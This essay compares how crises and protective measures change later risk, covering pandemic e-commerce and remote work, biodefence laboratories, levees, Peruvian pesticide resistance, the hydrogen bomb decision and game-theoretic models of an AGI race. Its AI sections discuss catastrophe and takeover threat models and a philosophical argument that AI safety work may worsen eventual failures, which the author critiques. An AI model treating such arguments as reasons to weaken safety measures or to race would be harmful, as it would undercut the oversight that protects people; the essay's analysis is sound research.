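Early in the pandemic, executives commonly said that digitization had sped up by years. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed them in July 2020 and reported that companies had brought forward the digitization of their dealings with customers and suppliers by three to four years. The retail table shows a similar lead, with the online share 4.4 years ahead of its trend in the second quarter of 2020. The executives described the change accurately, but a lead measured in the middle of a lockdown is weak evidence of how long it will last.

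Executives were also reporting on what their companies had built, such as a new website, a delivery contract or a set of video accounts, which card records don't measure. Companies mostly kept these. Alcedo and colleagues found that the proportion of active firms that had ever sold online kept rising after the online share of spending had fallen. Companies had become better able to sell online, but their customers had gone back to dividing their spending much as the old trend predicted.

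The successful forecast for remote work came from a survey, so surveys themselves were not the problem. That survey asked workers how many days a week their employers planned for them to work from home a year later, which is a narrower question than how far a company has advanced. Counting in years was not always a mistake either. Barrero and colleagues equate the lasting rise in remote work to almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace, a figure that is so large partly because that pace was very slow.

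Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, acted on the more optimistic forecast. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, bet that online shops' share of spending would permanently jump ahead by five or even ten years, and he expanded the company to match. In July 2022 he told staff that the bet had failed and cut about 10% of the workforce, nearly 1,000 people (Fortune, 2022). According to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Cuts Workforce 10% as Ecommerce Demand Cools*, his memo described the share as "reverting to roughly where pre-COVID data would have suggested". This agrees with the retail table, where the lead over the old trend had shrunk to 0.4 points by the second quarter of 2022. Amazon delayed or cancelled 16 US warehouse openings the same month. In May 2023 Shopify cut about another 20% of its staff and sold its logistics business, according to *Important team and business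 changes* (Ross, 2023). The reason given in that letter was to concentrate on the company's main work, so the failed forecast may not explain all of the second cut.

### Sunk costs and the quality of the service

One explanation for the difference is that people keep using a service when they have already gone to the trouble of switching and it has proved as good as what it replaced, and go back when it was second best. Shopping offers a test of whether the effort already spent on switching is enough by itself. If it were, online spending should have held up best in countries where more firms and shoppers had learned to trade online. Alcedo and colleagues found such a link for firms in their main analysis, but it did not hold when they changed the method, and they found no reliable link for shoppers. Their measure is crude, because it counts a shop that made one online sale in 2020 as having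 permanently learned to sell online. Still, the results suggest that most people who went back to shops could buy online but preferred not to.

The online share of spending followed the time people spent at home, especially in countries where governments paid more in support. Households had money and few places to spend it in person. That source of demand ended when the restrictions and payments ended.

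The evidence on remote work also suggests that quality mattered. About six in ten workers said working from home had gone better than they expected, and 13% said it had gone worse. Those who had been more productive than they expected wanted more days at home after the pandemic, and their employers planned more for them. Using a model fitted to workers' own reports, Barrero and colleagues attribute over 90% of the lasting rise in remote work to what workers and firms learned by being forced to experiment. The model also implies that a return to the old arrangements would cut output per hour by 3.5%, but it includes commuting in those hours, so part of that difference is commuting time rather than productivity at work.

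*Evolution of Work From Home* (2023) adds a reason why firms had not found this out earlier. During the pandemic, suppliers, customers and business partners all experimented at once, which gave firms information they could hardly have obtained on their own. A firm that tried video meetings in 2018 would have found that its clients still expected a visit.

Shoppers had less to learn, because Americans had been buying online for two decades by 2020 and most already had a fair idea of what it was good for. This fits Alcedo and colleagues' finding that the surge faded most clearly in industries that already sold a lot online. Pharmacies and restaurants had both sold little online before the pandemic. Pharmacies kept some of their gain, but restaurants lost theirs, presumably because a delivered meal is a poor substitute for an evening out. Clothing fits less well, because its online share stayed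 above trend even though shoppers can't try clothes on before buying them online. The explanation accounts for most of the pattern, but nobody appears to have tested it across industries with a direct measure of how good the online version was.

### AI adopted in an emergency

Suppose an epidemic or a loss of staff pushed hospitals, schools and public offices into using AI for work that people had done. By analogy with remote work, the uses most likely to last would be those that organizations had never properly tried, because of the set-up cost or doubts about the results, and that turned out to work about as well as the old way. Transcribing consultations and drafting routine letters are plausible examples. An AI tutor brought in because a school had no teachers seems more like restaurant delivery, since many parents would want the teacher back. If AI had caused the emergency, people avoiding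 it would reduce its use, but the pandemic offers no evidence of how much.

Two differences make the comparison uncertain. Many people already know what AI can do for them, and Barrero and colleagues find that the share of Americans who use it in their jobs has risen since December 2024 without any emergency. For familiar uses, a crisis might therefore produce a surge that fades, as the surge in online shopping did. Lasting changes would more likely come where rules or caution had kept AI out, such as letting it act on patient records without a person checking each step. However, AI systems are improving quickly, whereas takeout meals did not improve between 2020 and 2022. An AI service that was second best when an emergency began could be the better option by the end.

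Users would also judge quality from what they happened to see. Over two years of remote work, managers learned a good deal about whether the work was getting done. In a few months with an AI system, users would see its usual performance but could easily miss a rare and serious fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses and a hospital uses the system 1,000 times during the emergency, there is about a 90% chance that the hospital never sees it. The hospital would then have good reason to think the system was reliable, and would keep it.

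## Protection that adds to the danger: biodefence laboratories, levees and pesticides

A hospital that has seen no serious fault in its AI system may rely on it more, and so suffer more if a fault appears. Protection that people build or buy after a disaster can have the same effect. It may enlarge the hazard itself, as when research on a deadly microbe puts samples of it in more buildings, or it may encourage people to put more in the hazard's path. The next failure then does more damage, which gives people a reason to add more protection. This loop can continue without anyone making an obvious mistake, because each round may work well against the danger people had in mind.

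### The anthrax letters and the laboratories that followed

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American news organizations and politicians. The targets included NBC News, the *New York Post* and the offices of Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case* (2011). Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died.

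The US government responded by funding research on vaccines, treatments and tests, which required secure laboratories. US guidelines rank laboratories by biosafety level (BSL), from 1 to 4. High-containment laboratories are BSL-3, which handle microbes that can spread through the air and kill, and BSL-4, which handle the most dangerous microbes, such as Ebola. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts spending on new biodefence research after the letters at $1 billion a year. Several agencies funded laboratories from separate budgets, and none worked out how many the country needed.

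GAO struggled to count the laboratories. In 2007 it told Congress that the number of BSL-4 laboratories had risen from five before the 2001 attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned. But Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biosafety Laboratories* describes another GAO study that found only five in operation. Part of the difficulty is that a single site can hold several laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had two BSL-4 sites, one with two laboratories and the other with four. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reports that the number of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories registered with the government to hold dangerous microbes rose from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. The letters don't explain all of the growth, because the expansion had begun in the 1990s and the attacks sped it up.

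In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters alone. Ivins was a scientist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, the army's main biodefence laboratory. He had killed himself, so no court ever tested the case. The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review its science. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) confirms that the FBI had correctly identified the Ames strain of anthrax. But the reviewers concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. This weakened the case against Ivins but did not clear him, because the FBI also had other evidence, such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory.

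If the FBI was right, the government responded to an attack by a biodefence insider by giving more people access to dangerous microbes. Even if the FBI was wrong, the spores probably came from a laboratory, since scientists knew the Ames strain almost entirely from laboratory stocks. However, officials planned most of the expansion before the FBI accused Ivins, so they were not knowingly responding to an attack by an insider. The number of registered laboratories kept rising after the accusation, but laboratories take years to build, so many of the new ones must already have been under way.

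The government also restricted the work. Before 2001, federal rules covered only the transfer of listed microbes between laboratories. New laws in 2001 and 2002 made it a crime to hold such microbes without a peaceful purpose, required laboratories to register them, and had the FBI check everyone with access. By April 2009 the CDC had referred 48 organizations for possible penalties, and 13 of them had received fines totalling about $2 million. GAO found that nobody had evaluated whether the new programmes for vetting staff worked.

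### Do more laboratories mean more risk?

GAO reasoned that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, so adding laboratories must raise the national risk. The White House science office disagreed and also denied that the number of laboratories had grown. If each laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious release in any year (an invented figure), the annual chance of at least one release somewhere in the country would be 12.7% with 1,362 laboratories and 13.9% with 1,495.

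GAO's conclusion holds if the older laboratories stay as risky as they were. In this example, cutting the yearly risk at every laboratory by 9% would offset the risk added by the new ones. The stricter rules may have done that, but no agency was measuring the total risk, so nobody could know whether they had.

Accidents at high-containment laboratories can have ordinary causes. Builders digging beside a new BSL-4 laboratory at the CDC cut a cable that grounded its electrical system, and the agency learned of the damage only when it investigated a later power failure. No microbe escaped, but a leaking pipe did breach containment at Pirbright, a British research site. In July 2014, after lapses at its own laboratories, the CDC stopped shipping high-hazard biological material, as Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported. Three years later, GAO found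 that the federal programme that inspects such laboratories still fell short of its standards for effective oversight.

However, the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs those inspections, reported that no incident at a registered laboratory in 2024 posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. One year without such an incident is weak evidence about the risk of an accident that might happen once in several decades. The research has also produced useful medicine. The army institute where Ivins had worked helped to show that remdesivir protected monkeys from Ebola, and hospitals later gave the drug to patients with COVID-19. The number of laboratories reflects the added hazard but not the protection, so it can't show by itself whether the expansion made Americans less safe.

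### Virus research after COVID-19

COVID-19 belongs in this loop if the virus escaped from a virus research laboratory in Wuhan, but not if it spread to people from animals. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group on the question judged that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied information the group had asked for.

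Some researchers deliberately alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, to learn which natural strains to fear. Critics, who usually call this gain-of-function research, say that it risks starting the pandemic it is meant to prevent. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two coronavirus diseases. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually.

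After the pandemic the government tightened the limits, but slowly. In 2023 its biosecurity advisers and GAO both recommended stronger oversight, including of some privately funded research, which federal rules may not cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. In May 2024 the White House published stricter review rules that were to take effect a year later. Just before then, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in other countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. The officials missed his 120-day deadline, which fell in September 2025.

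In 2023 Global BioLabs, a research project at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation in 27 countries and 18 more under construction or planned. Most of their work does not involve making viruses more dangerous, so a country can build laboratories and restrict gain-of-function research at the same time.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), emphasizes how little changed. It argues that even a remote chance that such research had killed millions should have been enough to ban it, especially as few scientists do the work. Yet in August 2025 the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the episode to predict how people would react to an AI disaster.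 They are right that there was no global ban, but American policy did move towards restriction, mainly by withholding money. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 probably slowed the restrictions, because people who disagree about what caused a disaster have trouble agreeing on what to ban.

### Levees and the property behind them

A levee can add to the danger of floods by leading people to build more in the river's path. The American geographer Gilbert White made this case in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), writing that "flood losses are largely acts of man". He argued that towns relied too heavily on engineering and should also consider warnings, insurance and limits on building. Later researchers named this pattern the levee effect. Damaging floods become rarer, but they do more damage because more has been built in their path.

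Suppose a town has property worth 100 on a flood plain, and any flood destroys all of it. The river floods once in 50 years on average. A levee cuts this to once in 200 years, and over the following decades the value of the property behind it grows to 500.

| | No levee | Levee, same property | Levee, more property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a flood | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Property at risk | 100 | 100 | 500 |
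| Expected yearly loss | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Loss in a single flood | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of at least one flood in 30 years | 45% | 14% | 14% |

The levee works as its engineers promised, but the expected yearly loss rises from 2 to 2.5 because the loss per flood grows fivefold while the chance of a flood falls only fourfold. If the property had grown to less than 400, the levee would have reduced expected losses. The last row helps explain why people keep building. A family that lives behind the levee for 30 years has an 86% chance of never seeing a flood, and may take those dry years as proof that the land is safe.

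A higher expected loss doesn't prove that the levee was a mistake, because the people who chose to put the extra 400 of property there get some value from it. If being near the river earns them an extra 5% a year on that property, that is 20 a year, far more than the added loss. This defence is weaker when the people who profit from building are not the ones who would drown or pay for repairs.

It is hard to test whether levees cause building on flood plains, because governments tend to protect places that are already growing. In the 1950s, White and his colleagues found that flood-plain construction had generally continued in the 17 American cities they studied, despite two decades of federal spending on flood control. That fits the levee effect, but growing cities would have built on some of that land anyway. The Jamuna River in Bangladesh allows a better comparison, because the government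 built a long levee on only one bank in the 1960s. Ferdous and colleagues (2020) found that areas with stronger protection were more densely settled and had higher death rates during the 2017 flood. People without a levee may have been better prepared, though the two banks also differ in other ways.

Mård, Di Baldassarre and Mazzoleni (2018) used satellite images of lights at night to measure how close to rivers people lived after floods. In countries with little flood protection, people tended to move away from the river after a damaging flood. In countries with strong protection, their distance from the river did not change significantly, because people returned quickly and governments strengthened the defences. Of the flood research, this study comes closest to showing the whole loop, and it suggests that protection can make people less likely to avoid the river after a flood as well as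 before one.

Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, and Congress authorized better levees the same year. Burby (2006) reports in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* that the Army Corps of Engineers, which designed them, expected 79% of the benefits to come from new development that the levees would make possible. The official case for the project therefore depended on more people moving into areas at risk of flooding. After Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the defences in 2005, the federal government spent about $14 billion on stronger ones.

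### Pesticides in Peru's Cañete Valley

Pesticides change the hazard directly, because the insects that survive a spray are the ones that breed. Suppose one insect in 10,000 carries a trait that lets it resist a poison. Each spray kills 95% of ordinary insects and 10% of resistant ones, and the survivors multiply between sprays and pass on the trait unchanged. Each spray then multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary insects by 18. Resistant insects make up 37% of the population after three sprays and 91% after four, so the fifth spray kills only 17% of all the insects, compared with 95% for the first. A farmer who doesn't know why the sprays have stopped working may well spray more often, which speeds up the spread of resistance.

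In the 1950s, insecticides eventually worsened the pest problem for cotton growers in the Cañete Valley, on the desert coast south of Lima. According to a 1972 account by the Peruvian agronomist Teodoro Boza Barducci, the growers began adopting DDT and other new synthetic insecticides in 1949, and cotton yields rose from 494 kilograms per hectare in 1950 to 728 in 1954. But aphids were already becoming resistant, and other pests followed. The sprays also killed the insects that ate the pests, so species that had done little harm before became pests themselves. Growers switched to stronger poisons and shortened the gap between treatments from one or two weeks to as little as three days. In 1956 the yield fell to 332 kilograms, well below the 1950 level.

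The growers got out of the cycle by giving up the synthetic insecticides that had become part of the problem. At their request, the government banned these products in the valley except in special cases. Growers went back to older poisons such as arsenic compounds, which did less harm to helpful insects, and brought in more of those insects from elsewhere. They also stopped planting cotton on poor land and agreed on common planting dates, which left the pests without food for part of the year. The yield recovered to 526 kilograms in the next season and later ranged from 724 to 1,036.

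One valley without a comparison group can't show how much each measure contributed, and some of the later gain may have come from dropping the worst fields. The valley also had advantages that other places lack. Desert separated it from neighbouring farms, so pests from outside were less of a problem, and its growers could act together. A grower who stopped spraying alone would have faced resistant pests bred by his neighbours' spraying, which had also killed the insects that preyed on them.

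### An AI system that fails later and does more damage

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, a philosophy paper whose full title ends "a climb to Armageddon?", argue that work to make AI safe could have a similar effect. They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't keep her from falling, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall from four feet. The argument about AI has four premises:

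1. A safety failure will happen. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, that we should not provide AI safety measures. They ask readers to decide which premise to reject. They don't apply the argument to every precaution. Sterilizing a scalpel, for instance, doesn't help anyone build a more dangerous one.

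The levee example shows how much depends on the first premise. The levees did net harm only because they increased the loss from a flood by a larger factor than they reduced its probability. If an AI failure is certain, safety work doesn't make it less likely, so any increase in the damage makes the work harmful. But if safety work cut the chance of such a failure ever happening from 100% to 25%, the damage would have to more than quadruple for the work to do net harm. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025), a reply to a related paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argues that they have not shown that very powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. This objection weakens the case for certain extinction more than the case for a failure that kills 10,000 people, because an accident or criminals could also cause such a failure.

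Optimists say that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. They add that near-perfect safety needs fine control while damage needs none, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is far harder than hitting the wall. If AI itself does the safety work, its power to harm may at times exceed its power to protect, and one such moment could be enough for disaster. These arguments rely on analogies and don't show where the limit is. Air travel suggests that it can be very high, since investigators study every crash, and US regulators have kept fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same figure to draw the opposite conclusion about AI, because developers cannot trace a system's bad behaviour to a cause as crash investigators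 can.

Another reply is to limit the damage when a failure comes, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some such measures could be a great idea, such as handles fixed to the rock, which the climber can also grab as she falls. But they worry that mitigation might change when failures happen. Suppose damage grows with the square of a system's power. A system that always fails at power 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes it equally likely to fail at 5 or 15, the average power is still 10 but the expected damage is (25 + 225)/2 = 125. If mitigation also halved the damage, the expected damage would be 62.5, so the objection matters only when the measure limits the harm very little.

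The strongest objection to the argument, in my reading of the dispute's logic, is that it counts only the first failure.

Cappelen and colleagues raise the point themselves with the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first explosion will then be larger. They reply that the future is less certain than in this example, since the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Refusing to make AI safer helps only if an early, smaller failure leads people to stop or to build more carefully. If they carry on as before, the refusal has only added a disaster. The CT overdoses led hospitals to replace their scanners sooner, and the Katrina flood led to bigger levees, so a small AI disaster could easily lead to more AI.

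The third premise also holds for only some safety work. The chalk comparison suits training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that began as safety research and was arguably crucial to the commercial success of AI systems, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents*. It is less apt for a halt in development. In a discussion of *AI Safety* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a halt is the main measure many safety advocates want, and another observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising safety methods. If they would rush ahead anyway, withholding safety work wouldn't keep AI weak. Cappelen and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that AI that merely seems safe attracts more funding and so becomes powerful sooner, much as levees attract householders to flood plains.

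Sterri and Skjelbred add that preventing small accidents teaches people how to prevent large ones, which the climbing example leaves out. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, and want only to put more effort into winning a ban after one happens. They also warn that the more widely the economy uses AI, the harder AI becomes to give up.

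## Rivals: when danger becomes a reason to build first

A government that considers giving up a dangerous technology has to ask whether its rivals would give it up too. If it expects them to keep developing it, new evidence of danger can push it to build faster, because the more harm a technology can do, the worse it is to face an enemy who holds it alone. American officials argued over this in 1949 when deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb.

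### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, then sent his colleagues a memorandum that reopened a proposal Los Alamos scientists had made during the Second World War. They had suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, in a far larger explosion. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, but it gave the Americans no new information about whether the idea would work.

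The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists that advised the commission, met under J. Robert Oppenheimer at the end of October. The eight members present thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all of them opposed it. They saw no limit to the bomb's power except the difficulty of delivering it, since anyone could add more deuterium. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it outright. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought Americans could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. The six argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building the bomb, and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing atomic bombs. Yet in the same report the committee urged the commission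 to look at ways of producing more nuclear material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

Lilienthal's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the memorandum the commission's chairman sent Truman in November, shows that the commissioners opposed the weapon by three to two. Henry Smyth, one of the three, pointed out that it would be easier to reverse a refusal than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean, in the minority, answered that a public refusal would give the Soviets "a potential monopoly". He and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling such weapons, and to build the bomb if that failed. Two weeks later, Strauss argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that a Soviet programme might already be well along and that moral objections would not stop it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), who headed the armed forces, called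 it "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon and the United States not to.

The commissioners largely agreed about how dangerous the hydrogen bomb was. All five accepted that it could destroy 100 square miles or more and that ten such bombs might pollute the atmosphere (Strauss later reported studies that put the number in the hundreds). They disagreed about whether American restraint would influence the Soviets and whether atomic bombs would be enough protection if it did not. Anyone who answered no to both questions had more reason to build the hydrogen bomb the more destructive they expected it to be.

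In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced on 31 January that work on the weapon would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His instructions to Lilienthal that day were more cautious. He ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and left it to settle the scale of the work with the Department of Defense. He also ordered a review of American strategy, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a report that called for much larger conventional forces and better air and civil defence as well. In July Truman asked Congress for another $260 million for the commission's plants, to carry out the January decision.

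Other events besides the Soviet bomb put pressure on him. PBS places the decision in a run of bad news that included the Communist victory in China, and the Korean War began two weeks before the July request. But the officials' memoranda leave little doubt that fear of a Soviet monopoly mattered a great deal.

The evidence on whether the fear was justified is mixed. Both governments began urgent hydrogen bomb programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950, so the Soviets were not waiting to see what Truman would do, which supports Strauss. But the United States set off a hydrogen device in 1952, about three years before the Soviets tested a bomb of comparable design, and its atomic bombs eventually included one of 500 kilotons. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of an American weapons laboratory, concluded in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*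 (1975) that the committee's advice had been basically correct, because the United States would have been safe even if the Soviets had built the bomb first.

Nobody can say whether an agreement would have held because, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government raised the question with the other. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* explains that after Edward Teller's work in 1951 showed the bomb could be built, Oppenheimer dropped his opposition, largely because he thought a Soviet bomb was inevitable.

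### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war before the Soviets agreed to remove them. Both arsenals kept growing afterwards. The American counts below are official figures that the government later declassified, and the Soviet counts are outside estimates.

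| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,400 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |

The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew about twelvefold between 1962 and 1986. But it had already doubled in the two years before the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States added more warheads in those two years than in the five that followed, so the counts alone can't show that the crisis sped up the build-up. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, which suggests that the humiliation strengthened Soviet resolve. But the Soviets had begun developing some of their new missiles before October 1962.

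The crisis also led to restraint. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", because some messages had taken hours to reach the other leader during the crisis. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect most such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It still allowed underground tests, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after signing it. Both agreements reduced dangers the two countries shared, such as misunderstanding and fallout, without limiting the size of either arsenal.

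### Why a shared loss can drop out of the decision

David Tan, a finance researcher, has modelled a race in which fear of catastrophe doesn't slow anyone down. He first set it out in 2025 in *The Suicide Region* and revised it as Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do. V is the value of AGI if it works as its makers intend, and I is the cost of deploying it. The chance that it is safe is π, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − π. D is the loss that each rival suffers in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. S is the share of V that goes to the rival that comes second. The payoffs are then

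Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Each rival deploys as soon as leading pays better than following. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal, the term (1 − π)D appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

V = I/[(1 − 2S)π]

Tan expects the winner to take nearly everything, so he sets S at about zero. With I = 10 and π = 0.6, each rival deploys once V passes 16.7, however large D is. Suppose V is 30 and D is 50. The leader expects 18 − 20 − 10 = −12 and the follower expects −20. Leading is better by 8, although both would do better if nobody deployed, since each would then get zero. If D rises to 80, the payoffs fall to −24 and −32, but leading is still better by 8.

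If a rival were sure that nobody else would deploy, it would deploy only if V exceeded [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which is 50 when D is 50. Tan calls the range between 16.7 and 50 the "suicide region" because rivals inside it deploy something they expect to make them worse off. A larger D widens the region by raising its upper end.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first keeps the peace and loses nothing by waiting. A larger D then makes a first strike less attractive, because only striking brings the loss. This fits the Cuban missile crisis, in which both leaders stepped back from using their weapons but kept building them.

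### The saviour premium

Danger speeds up the race when a rival thinks itself the safer of the two. Let π_self be the chance of safe AGI if the player deploys it, and π_rival the chance if the other side does, both as the player sees them. With S at zero, the advantage of leading becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the extra reason to go first that comes from believing that a rival would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the new threshold:

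V = [I − D(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self

Here I is 10, π_self is 0.6 and π_rival is either the same or 0.5.

| Loss in a catastrophe (D) | Threshold if the rival seems equally safe | Threshold if the rival seems less safe | Threshold if nobody else would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 50 |
| 80 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 70 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 0 | 83.3 |

At D = 100 the player would deploy even worthless AGI to stop the other side from deploying its own. Both rivals can hold this belief about each other, though at most one of them can be right. Tan thinks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have justified building AGI this way.

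### Three assumptions behind the result

The cancellation depends on each player being certain that the other side will deploy if it waits. If the model instead gives this a probability q, the threshold for equally safe rivals becomes [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D]/π. At q = 1 this is Tan's result, 16.7. At q = 0.5 it is 33.3 when D is 50 and 43.3 when D is 80, so a larger loss again discourages the players from deploying. With π_self at 0.6 and π_rival at 0.5, a larger D speeds up the race only if the player thinks the rival is more than 80% likely to deploy anyway. A government that could persuade its rival that it might hold back would therefore weaken the rival's reason to hurry, even without a firm agreement.

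The second assumption is that both sides lose equally in a catastrophe. If the leader would lose 50 and the follower only 30, perhaps because the system would do most of its damage at home, the threshold with π at 0.6 rises from 16.7 to 30. If the follower would lose 50 and the leader 30, the threshold falls to 3.3. Dean and Strauss saw the hydrogen bomb this way, because its main victims would be people in a country without one. An AI disaster that killed thousands could hurt either side more, whereas human extinction would hurt both equally.

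Tan's prediction also depends on a disaster leaving each player's confidence in its own safety intact. He predicts that a warning shot, a disaster short of the worst, would raise estimates of D without making the prize less attractive, and would speed up the race if players think themselves safer than their rivals. But people also learn about π from a disaster. Suppose that D rises from 50 to 80 and a player who had put its own safety at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5 now puts both at 0.5. Its threshold rises from 8.3 to 20, so it becomes slower to deploy. A much smaller loss of confidence would stop the race from accelerating, since the threshold stays at 8.3 if π_self falls only to about 0.57.

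The effect of a disaster depends heavily on whose system failed. If the rival's AI caused it and π_rival fell to 0.4 while π_self stayed at 0.6, the threshold would drop below zero. If the disaster lowered both estimates by the same amount, to 0.5 for π_self and 0.4 for π_rival, the threshold would be 4, still below the 8.3 from before the disaster. General pessimism about AI safety slows this race very little, because the saviour premium depends on the gap between the two estimates. Each side could preserve that gap by blaming an accident on the other's carelessness.

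Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, but his thresholds use payoffs at a single moment and leave out what a player would gain by waiting, which could be large. If research raised π from 0.6 to 0.9, with D at 50, the suicide region would shrink from between 16.7 and 50 to between 11.1 and 16.7. The lower end falls too, so safer AGI would tempt players to deploy at lower values, though with less danger.

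### When a large danger makes restraint stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They work at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c from the added risk of catastrophe.

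When both keep to the baseline, each expects (A + B)/2. A country that secretly accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of coming first, but it brings the cost c on itself as well as on its rival. Mutual restraint is stable if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

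| Cost (c) | Rival's pace | Payoff from baseline | Payoff from accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 66 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 34 | 50 |
| 30 | Baseline | 60 | 46 |
| 30 | Accelerated | 14 | 30 |

When c is 10, accelerating gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer mutual restraint. When c is 30, a country that expects restraint does better by restraining itself. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate whatever the value of c, because it will bear c either way. The gap between 30 and 14 is the same as that between 50 and 34. Tan's cancellation therefore appears in this model too, but only once the rival is accelerating.

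Tan draws much the same distinction, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. Real races don't fall so clearly into one stage or the other. In the autumn of 1949 the United States already had atomic bombs but had not yet committed to the hydrogen bomb. Dean and Fermi both thought it worth sounding out the Soviets before going further.

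A disaster that raised c from 10 to 30 would make restraint possible in this example, but would not be enough to bring it about. Both governments would also have to see the danger the same way and know that the other did. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each to check what the other is doing. They concede that their model gives both countries the same beliefs and payoffs, which real governments may not have.

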